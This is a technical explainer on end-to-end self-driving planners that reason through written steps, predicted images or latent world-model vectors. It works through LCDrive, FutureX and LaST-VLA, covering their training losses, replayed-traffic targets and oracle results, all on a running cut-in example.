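# Latent reasoning with world models in end-to-end driving: building, testing and inspecting planners whose intermediate steps cannot be read

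## Driving planners, world models and reasoning without words

An end-to-end driving planner is a single learned model that turns camera images and the car's recent motion into a path for the next few seconds. Before producing the path, some recent planners write out reasons in sentences, generate an image of the road a moment ahead, or compute a chain of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent possible futures. A planner that works in vectors reasons without words, so an engineer cannot simply read its log to learn what led to the path.

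Suppose a planner is driving a car at 50 km/h. A silver car twelve metres ahead, in the lane to the left, is doing 40 km/h and has begun to drift right, about to cut in. The planner has a fraction of a second to produce a path that either holds speed or brakes.

### From separate modules to one model

Older systems split this job among modules. A perception module finds the silver car and estimates its position and speed, a prediction module forecasts where it will go, and a planning module picks a path. Engineers design the format in which each module passes its results to the next. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a planner of the same name, explains that the end-to-end approach removes these hand-designed interfaces and trains all the parts together. If the silver car's indicator is flashing and the interface has no field for indicators, a pipeline loses that information, but a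 jointly trained model can use it when choosing a path. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, add that a chain of modules struggles to capture how road users influence one another. However, the end-to-end approach remains fragile in rare and dangerous situations, where training examples are few.

The planner in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) has typical inputs and outputs. It receives 1.6 seconds of history from two front cameras and the car's own motion, and produces 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each waypoint is a position and a heading. Braking for the silver car appears in this output only as waypoints closer together.

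Papers often score such paths by average displacement error (ADE) or PDMS. ADE is the mean distance in metres between the planned positions and the logged trajectory, the path the human driver took in the recording. PDMS is the NAVSIM benchmark's score from 0 to 100, which covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort.

Models of this kind read and write in tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, but tokens can also represent image patches, movements or vectors. *Alpamayo-R1* turns a camera image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens, one for each square of 28 by 28 pixels. During training, it represents a path as 128 tokens, with one for acceleration and one for curvature at each of 64 waypoints. Tan and colleagues use only 64 tokens per path, because each token selects one of 1,024 predefined movements.

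A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an end-to-end planner that developers make by taking a model already trained on large collections of images and text and training it further to output driving actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, joins a 32-billion-parameter model that interprets video and language to a 2-billion-parameter part that produces the path. It takes input from up to seven cameras, and besides the path it can return written reasoning and short action labels such as "yield" or "stop".

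Many VLAs treat the whole task as one sequence: image tokens, then tokens for the car's own motion, then optional reasoning tokens, then the path. The model computes each item from everything before it, so the reasoning tokens can influence the path, but this order doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Written reasoning and three complaints against it

Language models often answer hard questions better when they write intermediate steps first, a practice called chain-of-thought that driving developers have adopted. *Alpamayo-R1* gives three reasons for using it: the model can explore alternative outcomes in text before it commits to an action, which also gives a safety monitor something to check; people can read the rationale; and the text supplies extra training signals. NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 video segments with written traces, each naming a driving decision and the causes visible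 up to that moment. For the cut-in, a trace might read, "Slow down to yield to the silver car, which is moving into the lane."

The company then trained two versions of a planner on this data, one with the written causes and one with paths alone. On difficult scenes, the best of six sampled paths was on average 0.868 m from the logged trajectory with written reasoning and 0.994 m without it, so the reasoning helped, at least on that measure. Complaints about written reasoning concern what it leaves out, how long it takes and whether the path follows it.

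Words describe geometry poorly. "Moving into the lane" does not give the angle, closing speed or remaining gap, which determine how hard to brake. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, gives the example of a trash bin and a stalled car, which are far apart in language but are both obstacles for a planner to avoid. Conversely, "edging over" and "cutting in" are similar phrases, but the difference between them on the road may determine whether to brake at all. A model could write out coordinates instead, but that makes the text longer, and *CoWorld-VLA* (2026) cites evidence that lengthy written reasoning may weaken critical visual information.

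Longer written reasoning takes more time because a model writes its tokens one after another. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that processing all the image and route tokens together takes about 17 ms, while writing 40 reasoning tokens takes 70 ms. The reasoning raises the total from 29 ms to 99 ms, just under the 100 ms that the paper treats as the usual limit for real-time driving. At 50 km/h, the car travels about a metre during those extra 70 ms. Tan and colleagues measured longer reasoning in a text-reasoning planner, with an average of about 72 tokens and some traces reaching 252. At the same writing speed, these would take roughly 126 ms and 441 ms.

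Developers have since reduced this delay without giving up written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning only when the scene requires it. It takes 160 to 190 ms to go from camera pixels to a path on a computer designed for cars, whereas the earlier 99 ms was measured on a workstation graphics card. Delay is thus a weaker objection than it was in 2025, particularly on routine stretches of road. It still applies to the cut-in, because such a model would need to write out its reasoning there.

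The third complaint is that a planner's actions may not match its written reasoning. In one stop-sign scene from *Alpamayo-R1*, the text correctly called for the car to stop and then accelerate, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. To measure the problem, the NVIDIA team converted each path into simple manoeuvres, extracted the intended behaviour from the text, and used fixed rules to check whether the two agreed on both speed and steering. They agreed in 62% of cases before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs. Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning raised a grading model's score for the text from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 53%. When the team also rewarded agreement, it reached 85%, and ADE improved from 2.12 m to 1.92 m.

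Training can therefore repair much of the mismatch. But agreement between the text and the path is a weaker property than faithfulness, which requires the text to describe what determined the path. A planner might select braking from the image tokens alone and also generate a sentence that fits. Tang and colleagues call this risk post-hoc rationalization, and a rule that compares words with manoeuvres cannot detect it.

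### Reasoning in vectors

The idea of reasoning without words came from language models. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary language model computes a vector at each position *t*, the last hidden state *h*ₜ, which reflects the whole sequence so far. It turns *h*ₜ into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks one word, and uses that word's stored vector as the next input, which loses much of the information in *h*ₜ. Coconut instead feeds *h*ₜ itself back in as the next input. The model repeats this a set number of times and then returns to words for the answer.

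Hao and colleagues started training with written solutions and gradually replaced the steps with vectors. At stage *k*, vectors replace the first *k* steps, and training scores the model only on the remaining text. This rewards vectors that help the model predict that text without requiring them to paraphrase the steps they replaced, which is one reason they are hard to read.

On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles designed to require search, Coconut answered more accurately than a model that wrote out its steps, and it generated far fewer tokens. When the researchers made Coconut switch back to words partway through, the results suggested that one vector could keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written chain commits to one. A driving planner could use that ability, because it may be unclear for a second or so whether another car will cut in or straighten up. But the evidence comes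 from GPT-2, a small language model, solving puzzles. Each vector also requires a full pass through the network, so the method saves time only when it needs fewer passes than writing out the steps would.

Later work changed what the vectors learn from. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), *CODI* trains a model to match its hidden states at particular steps to those of a teacher that reasons in words. The vectors then take on some of the teacher's step-by-step structure.

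Carmakers have also adopted wordless planning. The Chinese manufacturer XPENG says that its VLA 2.0 follows a "Vision-Implicit Token-Action" path and eliminates the "language translation" step. Monika reports in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* that in March 2026 the company's chief executive confirmed the system would start reaching customers that month. An engineer cannot tell from the absence of words what the tokens encode. They might hold a forecast of the traffic or only a useful summary of the current image.

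### World models

*Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) objects that current VLAs often go straight from observations to actions without modelling how the scene will change. *CoWorld-VLA* makes a related criticism of latent reasoning, namely that existing versions put too few physical and semantic constraints on their vectors. A world model answers both points. It is a learned function from a state and an action to the next state:

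*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ describes the scene at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the action of the planner's car, and *f* is the part the model learns from recordings. Feeding *s*ₜ₊₁ back in with another action gives *s*ₜ₊₂, and a chain of such predictions is called a rollout. In the cut-in, suppose the silver car keeps its speed. If the planner's car also holds its speed for two seconds, the twelve-metre gap shrinks to about six. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², about ten metres remain. A good world model would predict different next states for the two actions, and the planner could compare them before acting. Errors accumulate over a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one.

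Most world models for planning represent the state as a compressed set of latent vectors rather than a picture, so a rollout takes much less computation than generating video. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) reports rolling 256 candidate paths forward by eight frames in 0.8 seconds, after compression had made the model a hundred times faster. The system searched the candidates for one that would lead to a given goal, without using a trained driving policy. It came within 4.0 m on average of goals about 20 m away. The goals came from recordings of the real future, so the experiment tests the world model but does not provide a planner that a car could use. The 0.8 seconds is also eight times the usual real-time limit, which helps explain why planners that must run in a car evaluate far fewer futures.

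### One cut-in, four planners

Tang and colleagues sort 130 driving methods by the form of their intermediate step: language, visual or spatial structures, latent dynamics, or material from outside the model, such as retrieved cases, tool results or messages from other vehicles. The first three forms, plus a planner with no intermediate step, give four designs to compare on the silver car.

A planner with no intermediate steps turns images into waypoints using only its ordinary internal activations. If the planned path includes braking, an engineer cannot point to a separate forecast or reason for it. Such a planner can still drive well. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a compact camera-only planner with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on a single eight-GPU machine. In the AlpaSim driving simulator, it scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5,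 which write out their reasoning. The planners also differ in data and training, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but it is evidence against the view that good closed-loop driving needs written steps.

A planner that reasons in written steps produces sentences such as "The silver car is moving into the lane, so slow down and yield." A passenger or safety auditor can check that sentence against the video. However, it probably leaves out the car's distance and closing speed, and the planned path may not depend on it.

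A planner can use a predicted image of the road a moment from now as an intermediate step. In *FutureSightDrive* (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the model generates one future camera frame, with lane lines in red and three-dimensional boxes around important objects, then plans a path that fits both the current view and the predicted one. In the cut-in example, the frame would show a box around the silver car as it straddles the lane line. People can inspect the frame, and it preserves the spatial layout that a sentence leaves out. But the model has to use computation to generate pixels, and a convincing frame may still put the silver car in the wrong place.

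A planner with latent steps represents its intermediate steps as vectors. In one version, these vectors encode what the nearby cars will probably be doing after a proposed second of driving, and the planner can propose the next second from there. Designers differ on what the vectors should describe. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most recent systems encode the whole scene, and proposes one token per nearby road user instead.

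Tan and colleagues, whose planner alternates proposed actions with predicted futures, open with a cut-in where the latent planner holds back while the text planner drives forward. Across their cut-in category, however, the text planner had the lower ADE, at 1.884 m against 2.385 m for the latent planner. This result does not support the opening example, but it also does not show that reasoning in sentences suits cut-ins better, because the text planner was trained on over a hundred times as much driving data.

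## A worked design: alternating proposed actions with predicted futures

LCDrive (Latent-CoT-Drive) is a planner that Tan and colleagues at NVIDIA, the University of Texas at Austin and Stanford released in December 2025 and presented at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. It proposes one second of driving, predicts what the surrounding traffic will do in that second, then proposes the next second from there. It repeats this until it has covered five seconds of driving, does the same for another set of proposals, and then produces its path.

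### From camera images to a path

LCDrive keeps the single-sequence layout of *Alpamayo-R1* but fills the reasoning part with proposed actions and predicted futures instead of text. A small language model with about half a billion parameters processes the whole sequence. LCDrive uses two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto.

The proposals use the same 1,024 movement codes as the final path, so each proposal is already a piece of a possible path and doesn't have to be translated into movements. One code might mean roughly "1.4 metres straight ahead", the distance a car covers in a tenth of a second at 50 km/h. LCDrive proposes one block of ten codes at a time, which covers one second. There are about 10³⁰ possible blocks, far too many to try, so the planner samples from the ones that training has made likely.

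Two world-model tokens follow each block. They are vectors that summarise what nearby road users would be doing during that second. If *A* stands for a block of ten action tokens and *W* for a pair of world-model tokens, the reasoning starts from a summary of the past second, *W*₀, and runs:

*W*₀, *A*₀, *W*₁, *A*₁, *W*₂, *A*₂, *W*₃, *A*₃, *W*₄, *A*₄, *W*₅

The number of steps, *K*, is five here. A second branch has the same form but different proposals, so the number of branches, *B*, is two.

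In the cut-in, one branch might hold 50 km/h. Its first block covers 13.9 metres, and *W*₁ should place the silver car about nine metres ahead. If the other branch brakes at 2 m/s², its first block covers 12.9 metres, and the silver car should be about ten metres ahead. The difference is small after one second and grows with each further block. The model then continues the same sequence with its final path, so both branches can influence the waypoints. No separate rule scores the branches and keeps the better one, so the model has to learn how to use them during training.

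Each step takes ten action tokens and two world-model tokens, so the reasoning needs

(10 + 2) × *K* × *B* = 12 × 5 × 2 = 120 tokens,

plus a few that mark where parts begin and end. A hundred of the 120 describe the planner's own proposed movements. Tan and colleagues suggest that codes covering more than a tenth of a second would shorten the sequence considerably. Their timing table lists 42 reasoning tokens for LCDrive, so its delay figures apparently describe a shorter configuration than this one.

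The five steps cover the first five seconds of the 6.4-second path, so the last 1.4 seconds have no traffic forecast. The planner also cannot vary the number of steps, and it uses as many tokens on an empty road as when another vehicle cuts in.

### Two tokens for up to 64 road users

The researchers compute target tokens from labelled recordings to teach the model what a world-model token should contain. For each one-second window, they take the 64 nearest other road users, called agents, and describe each by its position, heading, size and velocity at ten moments, along with the four corners of its bounding box seen from above. All of these values are relative to the planner's car.

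An encoder then compresses the numbers in two rounds of attention, an operation that averages a set of vectors, giving more weight to those that better match a learned query vector. The first round uses one query to combine an agent's ten moments into one vector. The second uses two queries to combine the 64 agent vectors into two. Tan and colleagues take the encoder for single agents from an existing model that forecasts trajectories, so it already extracts features useful for prediction.

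This encoder's inputs include no lanes, kerbs or traffic lights. LCDrive can get information about a red light from its image tokens, but its forecast of the next five seconds contains only moving and parked road users.

Compressing 64 agents into two tokens also makes it hard to tell which part of a vector concerns the silver car. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* criticizes compact scene summaries for this reason and proposes one token per road user, which would let a planner refer to the silver car directly. In LCDrive's rollouts, using 64 world-model tokens per step instead of two would raise the total for the same five steps and two branches from 120 tokens to (10 + 64) × 5 × 2 = 740.

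### Three stages of training

Training begins with a base planner that does no reasoning. At each of the 64 places in the path, it gives a probability to every code in the vocabulary. The standard loss for such a model, the number that training tries to reduce, is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the code that matches the human driver's movement at step *i*, and *p*(*a*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives it, so the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to what the human did. The paper describes 100,000 training steps on PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset of recorded driving, but the conference appendix describes starting from an existing *Alpamayo-R1* checkpoint without text reasoning. Which account is right matters when comparing LCDrive with other planners, because that checkpoint may have learned from far more driving than the dataset contains.

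The second stage, the cold start, introduces the reasoning. Recordings show what drivers did but not the alternatives they considered, so Tan and colleagues had to create examples. They used a frozen planner, one with fixed weights, to sample two complete paths for each clip. This planner didn't reason, but it received the true states of nearby agents over the past second. The researchers then split the first five seconds of each path into five blocks and computed the world-model tokens that should follow each block.

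LCDrive learns to reproduce these sequences through teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every position instead of its own predictions. The action codes are trained with cross-entropy. The world-model tokens are vectors, so their error is measured as the distance between the predicted vector and the target. A weight of 0.1 balances the terms of the combined loss. The cold start takes 10,000 steps.

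After the cold start, LCDrive can produce proposals and forecasts in the right format, but nothing has yet rewarded it for proposals that improve the path. That is the job of the third stage, which uses the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. For each clip, the model samples eight complete answers, each with its own rollouts and final path. The reward *r* is the negative of the final path's ADE. In its usual form, GRPO then compares each answer with its group:

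advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the eight paths have an average ADE of 1.6 m. A path at 1.2 m has a positive advantage, so the update makes its tokens more likely, including the reasoning tokens before it. A path at 2.0 m has a negative advantage, so its tokens become less likely. Because the reward depends only on the final path, the update can reinforce a rollout just because a good path followed it.

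The added training took little compute by the standards of the field. The cold start and reinforcement learning together took 80 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, or 641 GPU-hours, not counting training for the base planner.

### Other drivers never react

The weak point of the cold start is how it fills in the future. A recording contains one future, the one that followed the human's action, and a proposal usually differs from that action. To get a target for the proposal, Tan and colleagues apply its ten movement codes to work out where the planner's car would be. They then take the recorded positions of all the other agents at the same moments, recalculate them relative to the proposed position, and run the encoder. In outline:

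target *W* = encode(recorded agents, as seen from the proposed position)

The action here changes only the viewpoint, whereas in a full world model it can change anything in the next state. Other drivers do exactly what they did in the recording, whatever the planner's car does.

Suppose that in the recording the human braked while the silver car moved across at a steady 40 km/h. If LCDrive proposes holding 50 km/h, the twelve-metre gap closes after about 4.3 seconds, and the target for the fifth block shows the planner's car hitting the silver car. A real driver in the silver car might have sped up or swerved back, but the target is still useful as a warning.

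Merging can produce a worse error. Suppose the human signalled and moved over, and a car in the next lane slowed to make room. If the planner proposes waiting instead, the target still shows that car slowing, which opens a gap that would not have existed. If the human waited and the neighbour kept its speed, a proposal to merge leads to a collision in the target, even though a real neighbour might have yielded. Replay can therefore mislead a planner about both cautious and assertive manoeuvres. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar lane change to argue that other drivers' responses can decide whether a manoeuvre is safe. NVIDIA similarly warns in its instructions for the AlpaSim simulator that, in an open-loop replay, an adjacent vehicle may continue along its recorded path when the planner's car changes lanes.

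Replaying the other agents' recorded behaviour is reasonable over a short enough time. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, also do this while changing the motion of the car carrying the camera, but only for about a second after the change, because drivers need roughly that long to notice and respond. LCDrive's first block fits within that limit, but the other four run well past it.

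How much this matters depends on how far the proposals stray from the human's path, and they seem fairly close to one another. In the version with true agent states, the two branches differed by an average of 0.41 m over five seconds, and by 0.35 m after reinforcement learning. Few drivers would respond to a shift of less than half a metre. But such similar proposals give the planner little training in emergency stops or sudden lane changes, when the reactions of others matter most.

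Replay is attractive because it needs no simulator and works for any recorded clip. But as Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) point out in *BranchDrive*, real data doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. They used the CARLA driving simulator to generate these alternative futures. Starting from the same moment in a scene, they ran an expert driver's choice and twelve alternatives: accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right, each at three strengths. Each alternative lasted 2.5 seconds, and then the expert took over again.

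Even in simulation, this was hard to do cleanly. The researchers began with 24,116 attempted runs and kept 606 scenes with 7,878 trajectories after checking that the runs matched until the moment of choice. A model given both the history and the action predicted the car's path with an average displacement error (ADE) of 2.20 m, compared with 4.24 m from history alone and 4.90 m from the action alone. The traffic in these scenes is simulated, so a planner trained on it would learn the simulator's model of how people react.

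*ReactDrive* uses real recordings instead. Its world model predicts other agents' positions and velocities from the history and the car's planned action, and it trains on the action the human driver took. Each response in the data is therefore a response to the action it is paired with, whereas LCDrive's cold start pairs the reactions to one action with a different action. Wang and colleagues report errors in the predicted agent paths 9.6% and 25.5% lower than those of the closest competing model on two sets of recorded driving. People comparing generated videos preferred the reactions of ReactDrive's agents in 96% of 623 pairs. Neither result shows that the model predicts correctly for actions nobody took, because the errors were measured against recorded futures and a reaction can look natural and be wrong.

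There is some evidence that reactive traffic also improves driving. During reinforcement learning, *PerlAD* (2026) gradually replaced recorded agent paths with a model's reactive predictions, and closed-loop driving improved as the reactive share rose. *MAPLE* (2026) lets the planner's car and nearby agents respond to one another inside the model's latent space, without an external simulator. Neither paper shows how much LCDrive would gain from reactive traffic, but the *PerlAD* comparison suggests that training with replayed paths may limit driving performance.

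### A reward for matching the recording

The conference abstract of *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* calls the third training stage "closed-loop reinforcement learning". In closed-loop training, the car usually acts and the resulting scene is fed back to the planner. LCDrive's training samples a path, measures its distance from the human's path, and goes on to another clip, so the cameras never show where the planner's choice would have led. The paper connects the phrase with the model's internal rollouts, in which scenes do feed into later proposals, but the model predicts those scenes itself.

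*AlpaGym*, a training framework built on AlpaSim, is closed-loop in the usual sense. It runs the planner in a simulator, scores the resulting drives and trains on them. If the planner drifts towards the kerb, its next camera image shows the kerb closer. According to *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the framework supports GRPO, the same method LCDrive uses, and includes a learned traffic model whose agents react to the planner's car. GRPO can therefore work in either setting, and the two systems differ in where the reward comes from.

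A reward based only on distance from the human's path can penalize good driving. Suppose the human waits a second before slowing from 50 to 40 km/h behind the silver car, braking at 2 m/s². A planner that brakes just as hard but starts a second earlier ends up 2.8 metres further back and stays there. Over the 6.4-second path, its ADE is about 2.3 m. If the group's average ADE is 1.6 m, GRPO would make this path less likely, although it leaves more room behind the silver car.

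*CLEAR* (2026) argues more broadly that planners improved by open-loop reinforcement learning still fall short in closed-loop driving. A developer can fix part of the problem without a simulator by changing the reward. The planner in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* also uses GRPO, but its reward penalizes collisions, too little clearance and a short time to collision, as well as departures from the human's path. Under such a reward, the clearance gained by braking early could offset some of the penalty for departing from the human's path.

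Matching the human driver brings some safety, because the recorded drivers mostly avoided collisions. In the version of LCDrive that predicts its own world-model tokens, reinforcement learning cut the share of clips with a collision in the first five seconds from 1.59% to 0.84%. The researchers counted collisions against recorded traffic, so the figure could change if real drivers took evasive action or failed to yield.

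### Results with true agent states

Tan and colleagues also tested how well LCDrive could perform with perfect information about the traffic. In these oracle tests, the model receives labelled agent states instead of predicting them. ADE here is the average over six sampled paths per clip, and lower is better in every column.

| Planner with true agent states | ADE (m) | Leaves the road within 5 s | Collides within 5 s |
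|---|---|---|---|
| No rollouts | 1.393 | 3.10% | 1.20% |
| No rollouts, after reinforcement learning | 1.397 | 4.22% | 1.71% |
| With rollouts | 1.268 | 3.41% | 0.91% |
| With rollouts, after reinforcement learning | 1.197 | 3.44% | 0.87% |

No car could achieve these results on the road. Even without rollouts, the planner receives the true states of nearby agents over the past second, which would require perfect perception. With rollouts, it also receives *W*₁ to *W*₅, which the researchers compute from what the other agents actually did over the next five seconds.

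That foreknowledge helps the planner copy the human. If the silver car brakes three seconds into the recording, the human behind it probably brakes too, so world-model tokens that contain the car's braking help the planner predict the human's. Some of the drop from 1.393 to 1.268 m must therefore come from knowing the future, and the rest may come from comparing actions. The researchers would need to test a planner that receives the same recorded futures but proposes no actions to separate the two effects, and they report no such test.

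The deployable version, which predicts its own world-model tokens, has an ADE of 1.668 m before reinforcement learning and 1.626 m after it, compared with 1.762 m for a planner with no reasoning. So the design still helps when the forecasts are imperfect, but the best oracle result is 0.43 m better than LCDrive's best result without oracle information. Accurate knowledge of the traffic over the past second, with no rollouts, reduced the error from 1.762 m to 1.393 m, about three times as much as the oracle rollouts did afterwards. A team with limited resources might therefore gain more from better perception than from better forecasts.

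The off-road rate rose slightly with oracle rollouts, from 3.10% to 3.41%, but in the deployable version rollouts cut it from 5.28% to 3.54%. The world-model tokens contain no lanes or kerbs, so they would be expected to help little with staying on the road, but the improvement in the deployable version means this cannot fully explain the oracle result.

Without rollouts, reinforcement learning did not improve the oracle planner's ADE and made its off-road and collision rates worse. With rollouts, it reduced ADE by a further 0.071 m. Tan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning activates a useful reasoning process that a planner without reasoning steps lacks. This is plausible, since rollouts let GRPO adjust which futures the planner explores as well as its final path. But the planner with rollouts also had information about the future, and reinforcement learning may simply have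 taught it to use that information more fully.

The results by type of scene give some support to this second reading. Reinforcement learning reduced the oracle planner's error in nine of fifteen categories. The largest drop by far, from 1.913 m to 1.220 m, was in cut-ins, where knowing what the other car will do is especially valuable. Error rose in the other six, including speed control (from 1.004 m to 1.675 m) and turning (from 1.652 m to 2.041 m). A general improvement in reasoning would probably have been more even across categories. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with and without rollouts only in the oracle setting, so the claim that it needs rollouts remains untested for a planner that a car could run.

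### Deeper and wider rollouts

To find out how much reasoning is worth the computation, Tan and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of steps and branches. All received true agent states, and none went through reinforcement learning. They tried two branches with one, two, three and five steps, which take 24, 48, 72 and 120 tokens respectively, and a single branch with five steps, which takes 60.

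Even the 24-token version clearly beat the planner without rollouts. The error kept falling as the researchers added steps, reaching 1.268 m at 120 tokens, and they report the largest gains when going from one or two steps to three, four or five. The curve stops at five steps, so we can't tell from it when adding more would stop helping.

Each added step gives these oracle planners another second of the recorded future, so a five-step planner receives five seconds of it. The curve therefore overstates what a builder should expect from depth alone, particularly since a deployable planner's forecast errors would accumulate with each step.

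The comparison of branches is easier to interpret because the second branch covers the same seconds of the future as the first, with the same recorded traffic seen from another proposed position. At five steps, two branches gave a lower error than one. However, the second branch also doubled the reasoning from 60 to 120 tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from having a second option to compare.

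## Other designs: what the latent steps are trained to contain

LCDrive's world-model tokens describe the positions and speeds of other road users because training compares the tokens with encodings of those positions and speeds. If Tan and colleagues had compared them with something else, such as the next camera image, the same two vectors would have held different information. The training target therefore largely determines what a latent step contains, including whether it forecasts anything. Other planners take their targets from their own view of the scene a second or two later, from large vision models that other groups built, or from written explanations and future camera frames. Developers have also given the vectors no target and trained only on the final path, with mixed results.

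### Predicting the planner's own future features

*FutureX* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds latent steps to existing planners. It uses TransFuser, an older planner that combines cameras with a laser scanner, and LTF, its camera-only counterpart. Neither planner writes out any reasoning, so the latent steps do not replace text.

The planner's encoder turns the sensor readings into an array of vectors, *z*₀, which describes the present scene. A policy network turns *z*₀ into a first path of eight waypoints over four seconds. An ordinary planner would stop there. FutureX cuts the path into *K* segments and runs a world model *W* on them in turn:

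*z*ₖ = *W*(*z*ₖ₋₁, *w*ₖ), for *k* = 1, …, *K*

The *k*-th segment of the path, *w*ₖ, is the action, and *z*ₖ is the predicted description of the scene after the car drives that segment. Another network, the summarizer, takes the first path and the whole chain of descriptions and outputs a correction to each waypoint.

If the first path in the cut-in holds 50 km/h, the gap to the silver car would be under a metre after four one-second segments. If the predicted features reflect that, the summarizer can pull the later waypoints back. LCDrive compares two proposals, whereas FutureX rolls a single path forward and then corrects it, without rolling the corrected path forward to check that the correction worked.

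Training minimises a sum of three losses. The latent loss compares each predicted description with *ẑ*ₖ, the description that the same encoder computes from the sensor readings recorded at that later moment:

latent loss = (1/*K*) Σ |*ẑ*ₖ − *z*ₖ|

The path loss measures distance from the logged trajectory, for either the corrected path or the first one:

path loss = *g* × (error of corrected path) + (1 − *g*) × (error of first path)

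The flag *g* is 1 if the correction removes more than a quarter of the first path's error, and 0 otherwise. If the error falls from 4 m to 2.8 m, a reduction of 30%, *g* is 1. If it only falls to 3.2 m, *g* is 0, and training treats the scene as one where the extra computation wasn't worth it. A car on the road has no logged trajectory to compare with, so the third loss teaches a small switch to predict the flag from *z*₀ alone:

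switch loss = −[*g* log *d* + (1 − *g*) log(1 − *d*)]

Here *d* is the switch's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a correction will help. The latent loss and the switch loss each have a weight of 0.1. When driving, the planner runs the world model only if the switch turns it on.

As in LCDrive's cold start, the recorded future followed the human's driving, not the planner's proposal. In the earlier example, where the human waited a second before slowing to the silver car's speed, the sensors would have shown that car about seven metres ahead after four seconds. The world model learns to predict those features even when the path it received holds 50 km/h and would leave a gap of less than a metre. LCDrive at least recalculates the recorded traffic from the proposed position. FutureX also computes the first path from *z*₀, so the path adds no new information for the world model, and the latent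 loss does little to make the predictions depend on it. The world model may just learn to forecast what the human went on to see. The summarizer can still use that forecast, since a gap that settles at seven metres implies a driver who braked, but this is closer to predicting the human than to testing an action.

With the switch in use, TransFuser's PDMS rose from 84.0 to 90.2, a gain of 6.2 points, and LTF's rose from 83.8 to 89.2. The switch saved little computation, because it turned the world model on in 86% of scenes with TransFuser and in about three quarters with LTF. Running the world model in every scene brought the scores to 90.6 and 90.1. (Another of the paper's tables gives 89.2 for LTF in that mode, in which case the switch would cost nothing.)

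The ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time, suggest that most of the gain comes from the latent loss rather than the correction. On LTF, adding the latent loss alone raised PDMS from 83.8 to 88.7, and correcting the path then raised it to 90.1. Lin and colleagues attribute the first increase to more informative scene features. If they are right, more than three quarters of the benefit comes from giving the encoder an extra task during training, and a builder short of computing time might keep the loss and skip the rollout when the car is driving. The correction mainly helped the car stay on the road and make progress, while the score for avoiding collisions barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6.

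Shorter segments also raised the score, from 87.8 with two segments of four waypoints to 89.2 with four segments of two. The paper lists its settings as two segments of two waypoints each, but that would cover only half of the path, so the default is presumably four segments.

### Matching a video model and a 3D model

FutureX's targets can be no better than its own encoder. *LaST-VLA* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its targets from two large models that other teams had already trained. Cosmos is a world model for video, and VGGT recovers three-dimensional structure, such as depth, from ordinary images. LaST-VLA uses both as teachers only during training and keeps their weights frozen.

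The planner is a VLA built on InternVL3, a vision-language model, in versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters. It receives one front camera image, a navigation instruction and the car's recent motion. Before it outputs the path, it generates 48 latent steps, each a last hidden state, as in Coconut. Three groups of twelve represent short-, medium- and long-term motion, and the remaining twelve represent geometry. The planner generates all 48 before proposing any movement, so they describe how the scene will develop without taking the planned movement as an input.

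Small networks called adapters translate the latent steps into the format of the teachers' features, and the loss measures how far the translations miss:

loss = *a* × path loss + *b* × (squared distance from Cosmos features + squared distance from VGGT features)

Training on recordings has two phases. The second swaps the two weights and changes what the action tokens, which encode the path, can attend to.

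| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the path, *a* | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Weight on matching the teachers, *b* | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Action tokens can attend to the image | No | Yes |
| Scenes | 24,000 difficult ones | All 85,000 |

Any planner of this type can learn to ignore its latent steps, and the block in phase one addresses this problem. The image already contains nearly everything needed to predict the path, and the action tokens can normally attend to it directly. Early in training the latent steps are noise, so using the image alone is the quickest way to reduce the path loss. The latent steps could then match Cosmos and VGGT very well and still have no effect on the driving. When the action tokens can't attend to the image, any information about the silver car that affects the path has to pass through the 48 vectors. The action tokens can still attend to the instruction and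 the self-driving car's speed, which are enough for holding a lane but not for reacting to a cut-in.

Two smaller restrictions serve the same purpose. The motion steps and the geometry steps cannot attend to each other in phase one, so each group has to learn from its own teacher. The adapters receive image features as well as latent steps, so they could in principle reproduce the teachers' output from the image alone. To prevent this, the researchers blank out a random part of the image features during training.

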